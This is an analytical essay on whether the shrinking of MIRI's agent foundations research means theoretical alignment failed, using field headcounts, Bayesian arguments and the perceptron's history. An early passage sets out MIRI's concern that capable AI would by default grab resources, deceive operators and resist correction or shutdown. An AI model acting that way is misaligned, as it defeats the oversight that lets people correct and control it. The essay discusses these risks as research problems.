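# Does the decline of agent foundations research show that theoretical AI alignment failed?

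## What was agent foundations, and what would it mean for it to have failed?

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and goals that would hold for any powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a chess program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the work in the early 2010s as its contribution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Agent foundations was central to alignment research then, but it is now a small part of a much larger field in which most researchers run experiments on existing models. MIRI ended its own agent foundations team in 2024. Some observers conclude that the theoretical approach to alignment failed. Whether they are right depends on what agent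 foundations was meant to achieve, how much of alignment theory it covers, and what counts as failure.

### Why MIRI wanted a theory first

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames alignment as the question of how to create agents that behave as the user intends. This is difficult because an agent can score well on its assigned task in a way nobody wanted, for instance by exploiting a bug in the simulator it trains in.

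MIRI's researchers were concerned with a harder case. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reserved "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. They expected systems this capable to be dangerous by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable agent would have incentives to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist changes to its design.

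In their view, testing alone would not remove the danger, because a strong search process finds solutions that its designers never considered. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

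Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted designers to know precisely what problem a system has to solve and why that system will solve it. Nobody could explain why a system works before it existed, but stating the problem was a theoretical task that could start at once.

MIRI took Claude Shannon's 1950 work on computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. Shannon described an idealised solution that lays out the tree of every possible continuation, then works backwards from the final positions to the best move. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut should approximate and has some basis for trusting the shortcut. MIRI hoped to develop the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

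The agenda left out much that matters for safety. Program verification, for example, is essential to reliable software, but a large community already studied it. MIRI wanted problems that were open to immediate progress, neglected, specific to alignment, and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. It worried about delegation because it worried about deception. If a system has incentives to manipulate its programmers, they should not ask it to design the safeguards against manipulation.

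Soares and Fallenstein allowed that engineers might reach superintelligence without their theory, using heuristics that nobody understood well, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. They also accepted the risk that their work would turn out to be irrelevant.

### The original problems

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each problem area.

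- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to statements that already follow from what it knows, such as the output of a program that it has read but has not had time to run?
- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it took some action, when the agent is itself a fixed program and will in fact take only one?
- Trust in successor systems, which MIRI called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent have good grounds for confidence in a smarter agent whose choices it cannot compute in advance?
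- Corrigibility: what kind of reasoning would leave an agent with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting it or switching it off?
- Value learning: how can a system learn what its operators want from examples, when any set of examples fits many different goals?
- Realistic world-models: how should an agent learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent?

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the decision theory problem is not trivial. Each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. When an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so this reasoning relies on outcomes that cannot occur. A satisfactory theory would have to account for the logical link between the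 two players. It would also have to cover an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

Value learning can also go wrong. If a system learns from many scenes of happy people, all labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are valuable. The system might then fill the world with smiling animatronic dolls.

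Four years later, two MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2018), drew most of these questions together under the name embedded agency. Their *Embedded Agents* contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. AIXI considers every computer program *q* that could be producing its observations and gives each the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, so simpler explanations count for more. It then selects the action with the highest expected total reward. The model works only because AIXI is outside its environment and more powerful than anything in it, since AIXI is uncomputable and the environments it considers are computable.

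Emmy, the other character, lives in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can modify herself and has to reason about herself. No screen or controller separates her from what she is trying to change. Every real AI system is in her position, but the standard theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei.

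Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency into four entangled subproblems. They kept the name decision theory, put logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models", and grouped successor trust, corrigibility and value learning as "robust delegation". They also added subsystem alignment, the problem of building a powerful search process that does not produce parts with goals of their own.

### How much of alignment theory is agent foundations?

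MIRI announced the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, when the agenda already existed, to distinguish this work from a parallel agenda on machine learning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) keeps the two separate as "MIRI-AF" and "MIRI-ML". In the narrow sense, agent foundations means work on the problems above, including their later restatement as embedded agency.

In the broad sense, agent foundations means any research that seeks a mathematical account of agency, reasoning and goals, whether or not it starts from MIRI's questions. The *Agent Foundations* tag page on the forum LessWrong collects much of it, including Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and work on "natural latents", variables that stay stable when two observers describe the world in different terms. Alex Altair, who runs a fellowship in the area, holds in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*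 (2025) that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, and that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects describe it. People often ask these researchers what experiments they plan, and Altair finds the conversations unsatisfying for both sides.

The broad project also does not have to aim at building a new kind of AI from scratch. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that MIRI and its early critics mostly valued an understanding of intelligence as a way to build such an AI, and so overlooked another use for it. Theorists may still use an understanding of intelligence to align neural networks, even if engineers build those networks without one.

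Theoretical alignment is broader still. It includes all alignment research that relies mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments, whereas empirical alignment relies mainly on experiments on existing AI models. Much theoretical alignment research doesn't need a general theory of agents.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for instance, seeks mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal workings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the procedure ARC hopes to develop. Researchers would monitor a model's training and detect structure as it forms. They would use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour, use the estimate to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that probability. The estimate is meant to work even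 if no one has ever seen the model fail catastrophically, whereas ordinary testing can measure only failures that turn up in the sample.

Singular learning theory studies how neural networks learn. It treats a network's error as a landscape, with a height for each possible setting of the network's parameters, and relates the geometry of the low ground to the network's behaviour on new data. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that this matters for alignment because a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. The work can be heavily mathematical. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the startup Resolution had AI agents write a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem about smoothing out irregular geometric shapes, and then used it to extend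 parts of the theory. The proof took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing.

Debate theory studies how a judge could supervise AI systems more capable than itself. Two systems argue for opposing answers before the judge, and theorists ask which rules would make honesty the winning strategy. The mathematics comes from the study of interactive proofs in computer science. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers debate in the same unit as the off-switch game, a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. That game is closely related to the corrigibility problem, so the line between agent foundations and neighbouring fields is not sharp.

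Some newer organisations are also theoretical but don't descend from MIRI's agenda. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims to give AI safety the kind of exact definitions and mechanisms that cryptography already has, with guarantees that can be analysed before deployment. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

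### The disputed inference

The argument from decline to failure usually comes as a story about a field growing up. Early theorists reasoned about idealised agents, sometimes with unlimited computing power. Then neural networks arrived, and researchers moved to experiments because experiments could tell them when they were wrong. As an argument, the story has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The share of alignment research that goes to agent foundations fell.
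2. It fell because informed people judged the work unpromising.
3. They judged correctly.
4. What holds for agent foundations holds for theoretical alignment as a whole.
5. Therefore, theoretical alignment failed.

Premise 1 is about research share, which is the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in one line of work divided by the number in the whole field. A share can fall because the line of work shrank or because the rest of the field grew. It also depends on what counts as part of the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts all technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, including methods for containing a model that nobody has managed to align. According to Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026), most of the safety community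 contributes to that problem indirectly, so counting only direct work would make the denominator far smaller.

Premise 2 is about why researchers left. Researchers leave a subject when they lose faith in it, but also when grants run out, when better jobs open elsewhere, or when they come to expect powerful AI before they could finish the work. Premise 3 infers what is true of the theory from what people believed about it, but informed people can be wrong together. Premise 4 requires the different kinds of theory to share a flaw. For example, an obstacle to defining a good decision for an embedded agent would also have to be an obstacle to ARC's estimates or to proofs about debate.

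The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four a joint probability of 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. These figures are illustrative, and a low total would not show that the theory succeeded, because an agenda can be hopeless even if every researcher who left it did so for the money.

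### Five senses of failure

The word "failed" in the conclusion is ambiguous, and people who disagree about agent foundations often have different meanings in mind.

| Sense of "failed" | What would have to be true | What could still be the case |
|---|---|---|
| Its claims are false | The theorems contain errors, or their assumptions do not fit the systems they are supposed to describe | Corrected claims might serve the same goal |
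| Its goal is unreachable | No amount of time, money or talent would produce the theory | Partial results might be useful |
| It is too slow | The theory would arrive after the AI systems that needed it | The theory might be sound, and complete in the end |
| Its results go unused | The people who build AI systems do not draw on them | The results might be correct, and useful later |
| Its institutions closed | The organisations behind the work shut down or moved on | Other people might carry on the work |

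An agenda is a dead end only if its goal is unreachable. Whether it is too slow depends instead on timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or far exceeds human ability. The same thirty-year research programme would be too slow if superintelligence is five years away, but would finish decades early if it is sixty years away.

Judging whether the goal is reachable also requires some agreement on what the goal was. Soares and Fallenstein thought progress on their problems was possible but were unsure that anyone could fully solve them. In the meantime, they wanted a set of concepts for designing and judging practical methods, which is less than a finished theory of intelligence. A critic who expects a proof that a particular AI system is safe is applying a much stricter test.

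A research program can fail in one of these senses and succeed in the others, as an example from chess shows. Suppose a research group in 1950 had set out to build a machine that played perfectly by searching Shannon's entire tree. The tree is far too large to search, so the group would have missed its goal regardless of time or funding. Its central claim would still have been true, since working backwards through the full tree does find the best move. Its ideas would also have been useful, because trees and backtracking became the basic tools of computer chess, in programs that search a small part of the tree and estimate the rest.

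## Has the work shrunk, or has the rest of the field grown?

Both happened, mostly at different times. From about 2015 to 2022, agent foundations gained researchers but made up a shrinking share of safety research, because other kinds grew much faster. The number of agent foundations researchers fell later, mainly when MIRI closed its team in 2024. Theoretical alignment as a whole does not seem to have shrunk. These conclusions rest on small, rough counts, and some would change with a different counting method.

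### Counting by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists the organisations that do technical AI safety research, with a founding year and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each. Stephen McAleese estimated the FTEs by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then making "an intuitive guess". The total was about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, compared with the roughly 300 McAleese had estimated in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. A curve fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 shows technical FTEs growing by 21% a year.

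Each organisation is assigned one category. Three active organisations are listed under agent foundations: Altair's Dovetail Research with five FTEs, Kosoy's group CORAL with two, and Orthogonal with one. MIRI is also listed there, with ten FTEs and a closing date of 2024, and again in the non-technical table, with five people working on advocacy.

The post's technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, which is also the figure in the text. Three of the listed groups closed in 2024: MIRI's team, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a research group at New York University. Together they had 25 FTEs, which leaves 604 for 2025.

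The founding and closing dates make it possible to work out a research share for earlier years too.

| Year | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical FTEs | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 56 | 17.9% |
| 2022 | 17 | 386 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1.3% |

Agent foundations grew by 70% between 2015 and 2022, but its share of the field fell by three quarters. Over the next three years, its numbers halved while the field kept growing. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 243 of the field's FTEs in 2025, and only one of these, at Orthogonal, is in agent foundations. A hundred are at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which McAleese classes as evaluators, organisations that test what AI models can do and how they behave.

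Logarithms can separate the two causes of the fall since 2022. Because a share is a ratio, the logarithm of its change is the difference between two simpler logarithms:

ln(new share ÷ old share) = ln(8 ÷ 17) − ln(604 ÷ 386) = −0.75 − 0.45 = −1.20

The drop from 17 FTEs to 8 contributes 0.75 of the 1.20, or about 63%. The growth of the field contributes the other 37%.

The share would have fallen even if MIRI had kept its team. With those ten people still in place, agent foundations would have had 18 of 614 FTEs in 2025, or 2.9%. To keep its 2022 share, it would have needed about 27 FTEs, ten more than it had that year.

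### How much the split depends on past team sizes

The weakest part of this calculation is the figure for 2022. McAleese assumed that every organisation has always been as large as it is now. For example, Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the table, so it is counted as having 30 in 2010. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people. McAleese agreed that the figure for that year was too high.

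This assumption overstates the field's past size and so understates its growth. McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, used a different assumption, that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily to its current size. The table below applies both assumptions to the 2025 data. It also includes a version that keeps the 17 agent foundations FTEs but uses McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300 for the whole field.

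| Assumption about 2022 | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical FTEs | Research share | Part of the later fall due to lower numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams were as large as in 2025 | 17 | 386 | 4.4% | 63% |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate of the field was right | 17 | 300 | 5.7% | 52% |
| Teams started with one person and grew steadily | 12 | 158 | 7.5% | 23% |

The steady-growth rule, by contrast, probably underestimates the field, since its figure is about half of McAleese's estimate at the time. For instance, it assigns Anthropic only 11 safety researchers in 2022, and one person to every group founded that year. But McAleese's estimate is uncertain too. A commenter on the 2022 post noted that AI Watch, a database behind another widely quoted figure of 300, left out ARC and several other organisations.

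The shrinking of agent foundations and the growth of the rest of the field each plausibly explain about half of the fall in its share since 2022. In all three versions, the share fell steeply and both causes contributed. None of them supports a precise split, particularly with so few people working in agent foundations. Three more would have raised its 2025 share from 1.3% to 1.8%.

### Who is missing from the count

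McAleese's table probably undercounts safety researchers at the large AI companies. It lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter believed Google DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety, and accepted that this could leave out many people who work on it some of the time.

How many people this excludes depends on what counts as safety research. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Most of them are on teams that turn newly trained models into products. Adding 500 to McAleese's total would cut the agent foundations share to about 0.7%.

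McAleese's total may also be too low even by its own criteria. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for some time. The commenter suggested that if this pattern continues, the current total is 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from the changed rule about team sizes, so the correction needed may be smaller.

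Other omissions make agent foundations look smaller than it is. McAleese's table has rows for two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but hardly anyone else who works alone or on a personal grant. A researcher who left MIRI in 2024 and kept working on the same problem would therefore disappear from the count. The table has no row for Demski or Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agents* at MIRI, though both appear in Arb Research's review of work from 2025. Demski appears under both agent foundations and "tiling agents", the study of how an agent can modify itself without losing its goals. Garrabrant is the first author of a paper on causality between levels of abstraction.

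This error would be largest if all ten members of MIRI's team had continued full-time elsewhere. The true share in 2025 would then be the 2.9% calculated above, more than twice the published figure but still well below the 4.4% of 2022.

McAleese gives each organisation a single category, which hides more theorists. All 50 FTEs at the AI Security Institute are under evaluations, although the institute also had an alignment team that worked on theory. Google DeepMind's 30 are under miscellaneous research, but according to *PSA* some people there do agent foundations work, and nobody has published how many.

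### Counting theoretical alignment more widely

McAleese's table also allows a rough count of FTEs across theoretical alignment as a whole. It lists four at ARC and one working on provably safe AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. It also lists eight at Timaeus, which develops singular learning theory, and two at Simplex, another group with a theoretical focus, but classifies both groups under interpretability.

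With these four added, theory had 21 FTEs in 2022 and 23 in 2025. Its share of the field fell from 5.4% to 3.8%, entirely because the rest of the field grew. Almost the same number of new theorists at Timaeus, Simplex and ARIA replaced the ten at MIRI, but they studied different problems.

The true increase may have been larger, because the 2022 figure again assumes constant team sizes. According to its hiring notice for early 2022, ARC had two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to add one or two more, but the table lists four for that year.

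Arb Research counts by research agenda instead of by employer, which brings in independent researchers and theorists inside larger organisations. Its 2025 review has nine entries under theory. Leaving aside the one for agent foundations itself, the estimates run as follows:

| Theory entry in the 2025 review | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (describing an AI's goals independently of its hardware) | 1–10 |
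| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works given enough resources) | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's line of work) | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal models of properties such as power-seeking) | 1–10 |
| Other work on corrigibility | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Total | 14–73 |

That total is between 2% and 12% of McAleese's 604 FTEs for the whole field. The range is wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and could estimate only "1–10" FTEs for most of them. Adding the rows also counts some people twice, such as John Wentworth and David Lorell, who appear under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. Shallow Review's *Methodology* confirms that the same people and work can appear in several places.

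The nine entries name 41 different people, 20 of them in the six entries closest to agent foundations in the broad sense: agent foundations itself, tiling agents, the two on corrigibility, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. The lists are only samples, and not everyone named necessarily works full time. Even so, 20 active people is rather different from McAleese's figure of eight FTEs.

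These reviews are less useful for measuring change over time. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), warned that its categories overlapped substantially. The number of links in the annual reviews rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers attribute this partly to searching harder. They also reorganised the categories between the last two editions. They estimate that the field is growing at around 20% a year, close to McAleese's 21%.

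The difference in scale between theory and other work is easier to see. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that evaluations alone occupied more than 100 FTEs, which is more than the highest total for the eight theory entries a year later.

### A share of which field?

Every share so far has used technical AI safety as the denominator. Nguyen and Barnett count only direct work on aligning superintelligent AI, which gives a much smaller denominator. Their post first appeared in June 2026 under the title "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was doing this work.

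Nguyen and Barnett listed only a few groups and people working directly on alignment: ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers at universities or on their own. The work they classed as indirect included evaluations, policy and methods for controlling models that may be misaligned. They weren't accusing anyone of a mistake, and pointed out that neither of them worked on alignment either.

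One commenter replied that "probably a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, including people who study how models generalise from their training, examine their internal workings or develop better ways to supervise them. The commenter expected many lessons from current models to carry over to more powerful ones. Most investment had gone into incremental improvements, partly because many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and then use them to help with the next ones. The commenter still thought machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalued foundational work.

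Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and added the words "directly" and "superintelligent" to it. They said they had no strong opinion on exactly where to draw the line.

The two sides mostly agreed about who was doing what, but disagreed about whether work on current models counts as work on superintelligent ones. That is a prediction about AI, so counting researchers can't settle it. Another commenter noted that "alignment" can mean finding a method that works for AI of any capability, or finding one that works for the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and far more of the field can claim to be working towards it.

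The choice greatly affects the research share. If "a few hundred" means 300, the 23 theory FTEs in McAleese's table are about 8% of direct alignment work. On Nguyen and Barnett's list, theorists may be a majority. Even that list has gaps. A member of CORAL pointed out in the comments that CORAL works on alignment too, and it is one of only three active organisations that McAleese classes as agent foundations.

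### New theory organisations in 2026

No full count of the field has appeared for 2026, but several theory groups have started or announced plans to grow. Resolution, which is on Nguyen and Barnett's list and launched in June as Sequent, has the largest plan. Geoffrey Irving, previously the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, leads the organisation, which combines the institute's alignment team with researchers from Timaeus. Its founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years and $100–150 million in initial funding. If the early work went well, they would try to raise at least ten times more. They wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory at the time.

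Those are large numbers for this part of the field. If technical AI safety keeps growing at 21% a year, it will have about 1,070 FTEs in 2028. Resolution alone would then make up 4% to 7% of them, more than all the theory groups in McAleese's table had in 2025.

But not all of Resolution's staff will be new theorists. Many of its first staff already worked on alignment theory at the AI Security Institute or Timaeus, so their move adds nobody to the field. Resolution also plans to run experiments alongside its theoretical work and needs engineers to automate both. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be competing with other groups for them. Timaeus was hiring three research scientists and an engineer in April 2026, two months before Resolution launched.

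ARC has grown much more slowly. Its founder, Christiano, returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he expected it to "likely grow rapidly over the next few months" and promised another round of researcher hiring. Since his return, ARC's team page has listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano, only one more than in McAleese's 2025 table. ARC recruits mainly for visiting positions that typically last ten weeks. Most of its permanent researchers started that way, so some visitors may eventually become permanent too.

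Headcounts may also become a poorer measure of theoretical work. Resolution wants to spend much of its money on computing because it expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research. An organisation with 40 employees and a large computing budget might produce more than four times as much mathematics as MIRI's ten researchers could have.

It is less clear how much of this growth will reach agent foundations. Resolution lists it, grouped with game theory, among several areas of interest, but plans to cover only some of them at first, depending on which research directors join. Theoretical alignment could therefore recover much of its lost share by 2028 while agent foundations stays about as small as it was in 2025.

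## How much does a decline count as evidence against a research programme?

A decline is evidence that an agenda is a dead end only to the extent that dead ends decline more often than sound agendas, meaning those that can reach their goal, even slowly. Both kinds lose researchers, so the number of people who left agent foundations means little without some idea of how many would have left a sound agenda in the same circumstances.

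### Updating on a decline

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds of a dead end after the decline = odds before it × P(decline | dead end) ÷ P(decline | sound agenda)

P(decline | dead end) is the probability of a decline if the agenda is a dead end. The likelihood ratio compares this with the probability of a decline if the agenda is not a dead end. If the ratio is 1, even a steep decline is no evidence either way.

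Suppose an observer thinks a research agenda is equally likely to be sound or a dead end, and gives a dead end a 0.9 chance of declining. After a decline, the probability that the agenda was a dead end depends on how likely a sound agenda was to decline.

| What the observer knows | Chance that a sound agenda declines | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a dead end after the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
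| Only that the agenda declined | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Short timelines would have thinned out a sound agenda too | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| The decline came despite ample time and money | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |

In the first case, for example, the new belief is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for agent foundations, but they show how two people can accept the same headcounts and still draw very different conclusions.

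The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so the decline does little to settle a disagreement between people who began far apart. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a dead end moves to 27%, and someone who thought there was an 80% chance moves to 86%.

Some evidence suggests that decline is normal. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) examined 1.5 million preprints in 175 fields, from physics to quantitative finance, and found that the fields consistently rose and then fell. Activity followed a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that climbs quickly and tails off slowly. On such a curve, about 37% of a field's papers appear before its peak, so a field that has started to decline usually has most of its papers still to come.

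This suggests that the chance of a sound agenda declining is not small. It can't be used to estimate that chance for agent foundations, however, because a field can also fade after answering its main questions. Agent foundations should be compared with sound agendas that lost their researchers before reaching their goals, and a count of papers can't distinguish those from fields that faded because they had finished their work.

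### When something else explains the decline

A wet pavement suggests that it rained. If we then learn that a sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, even though the sprinkler did nothing to prevent it. Confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others, which statisticians call "explaining away" (Wellman and Henrion, 1993, *Explaining 'explaining away'*).

The figures in the table follow this pattern. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 62% chance that short timelines were driving people out of the field. A sound agenda's chance of declining is then 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.60. After seeing the decline, the observer raises the probability of a dead end from 50% to 60% and the probability that short timelines were driving people out from 62% to 72%. If the observer then confirms that short timelines were driving people out, the probability of a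 dead end drops back to 51%, but if the observer rules that out, it rises to 82%.

In this example, confirming the other cause removes most of the evidence against the agenda. It never lowers the belief below 50%, because it isn't evidence in the agenda's favour.

Explaining away the decline by another cause also requires that cause to be independent of how well the research was going. If funders withdrew because they had concluded that the theory was making no progress, the loss of money partly reflects that judgement and can't be used to explain it away.

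Sometimes confirming one cause makes another more likely, as Wellman and Henrion also point out. Suppose a rich patron would keep even a hopeless agenda going, while researchers with a sound agenda could usually find new money if the patron left. Say a dead end has a 0.9 chance of declining when money is short and 0.2 when it is plentiful, while a sound agenda has chances of 0.3 and 0.1. If a dead end and a sound agenda were equally likely to begin with, a decline would imply a 75% chance of a dead end if money was short, but only 67% if it was plentiful. Whether a funding cut weakens a decline as evidence of a dead end therefore depends on whether sound work would have survived the cut.

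An observer also risks counting the same evidence twice. If researchers left because they had produced few results, and the observer has already accounted for the lack of results, their departures add little further evidence.

### Twenty departures may be two opinions

Twenty people leaving a field would count as twenty judgements against it only if each had assessed the work alone. In practice, researchers watch one another, and economists have studied the effects of this.

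Suppose each researcher forms a private impression of an agenda, and each impression has a two in three chance of being right. They decide in turn whether to stay or leave, and each can see what earlier researchers decided but not why. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own impression. If the first two leave, the third should leave as well, even with a favourable impression, because two unfavourable impressions outweigh one favourable one. The fourth and everyone after that are in the same position.

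An impression that is right two times out of three has a likelihood ratio of 2. Twenty independent departures based on such impressions would multiply the odds of a dead end by 2<sup>20</sup>, which is more than a million. In the sequence above, only the first two departures contain any information, so all twenty multiply the odds by only 4. This raises an observer's probability of a dead end from 50% to 80%.

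It also means the group can easily be wrong. If the agenda is sound, the first two researchers both form unfavourable impressions with probability 1/9 and both form favourable ones with probability 4/9. Otherwise their impressions cancel out and the next two researchers start afresh. The group therefore abandons a sound agenda one time in five.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review thirty years of research on such sequences, which they call information cascades. People can pool information efficiently by watching others, but a cascade can stop a group from learning anything more. Because so little information supports the resulting behaviour, one convincing public result can reverse it.

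Real researchers are better informed than the ones in this model, since they publish, argue and explain why they left. But they also share teachers, employers and funders. When one funder stops paying for ten positions, the ten departures reflect one decision. So do the ten full-time equivalents that agent foundations lost when MIRI closed its team. The researchers may each have had an opinion about the theory, but we can't infer it from the closure.

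Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, provide evidence from biology that agreement within a close community is weaker evidence than it seems. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes, from 3,363 articles, with the results of large automated experiments, and found that claims from centralised communities held up less often. The study concerned findings that scientists endorsed rather than agendas that they abandoned, but in both cases the weight of agreement depends on whether the people who agree checked independently.

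### Neural networks after the perceptron

Neural networks are the best-known example of a research programme that collapsed and came back. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of its connections. He proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights would learn, in a finite number of steps, any classification it could represent.

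But it could not make many classifications. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> switches on when its weighted input exceeds a threshold *θ*. To switch on for each input alone, it needs *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ* and *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> must be more than 2*θ*. To stay off when there is no input, it needs *θ* ≥ 0. But then *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is also more than *θ*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

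Adding a layer solves the problem, but nobody had a general method for training more than one layer. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that two of the three main American groups had already left the field when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Their book is popularly blamed for ending research in the field by exposing these limits.

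Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that he stopped working on neural networks mainly because those attempts failed. By about 1965 the group was having more success with adaptive antennas, which used the same learning algorithm to reduce interference.

The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had failed at the same problem, and its funding was running out. The group moved to robotics and symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. This decision was not wholly independent of the critics, since Minsky had been a consultant to SRI and the group hired one of his former students to teach it the programming language LISP.

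Rosenblatt carried on, but could not get the money for a large project. The Office of Naval Research, probably his only major sponsor, made small grants. American science funding had grown more slowly since about 1965, and a rule attached to the 1970 defence budget required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

By then many people believed that Minsky and Papert had shown the whole approach to be hopeless, but their proofs covered only the single-layer perceptron. They described their view of networks with more layers as an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing it an important research problem. Olazaran later argued that the broader reading of the book took hold because symbolic AI had become the established approach and controlled resources.

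A few researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. The field revived in the 1980s with back-propagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how each weight should change. It could train networks with several layers, and today's language models are neural networks trained this way.

Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's case was not intrinsically superior to their opponents'. This partly reflects his method, since he follows a school of sociology that treats one side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, so it can't be the cause. His own interviews, however, show that the researchers faced a real technical obstacle and left after failing to overcome it. They were right that no one knew how to train the networks, but this didn't mean that no method existed.

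### Kelvin's vortex atom

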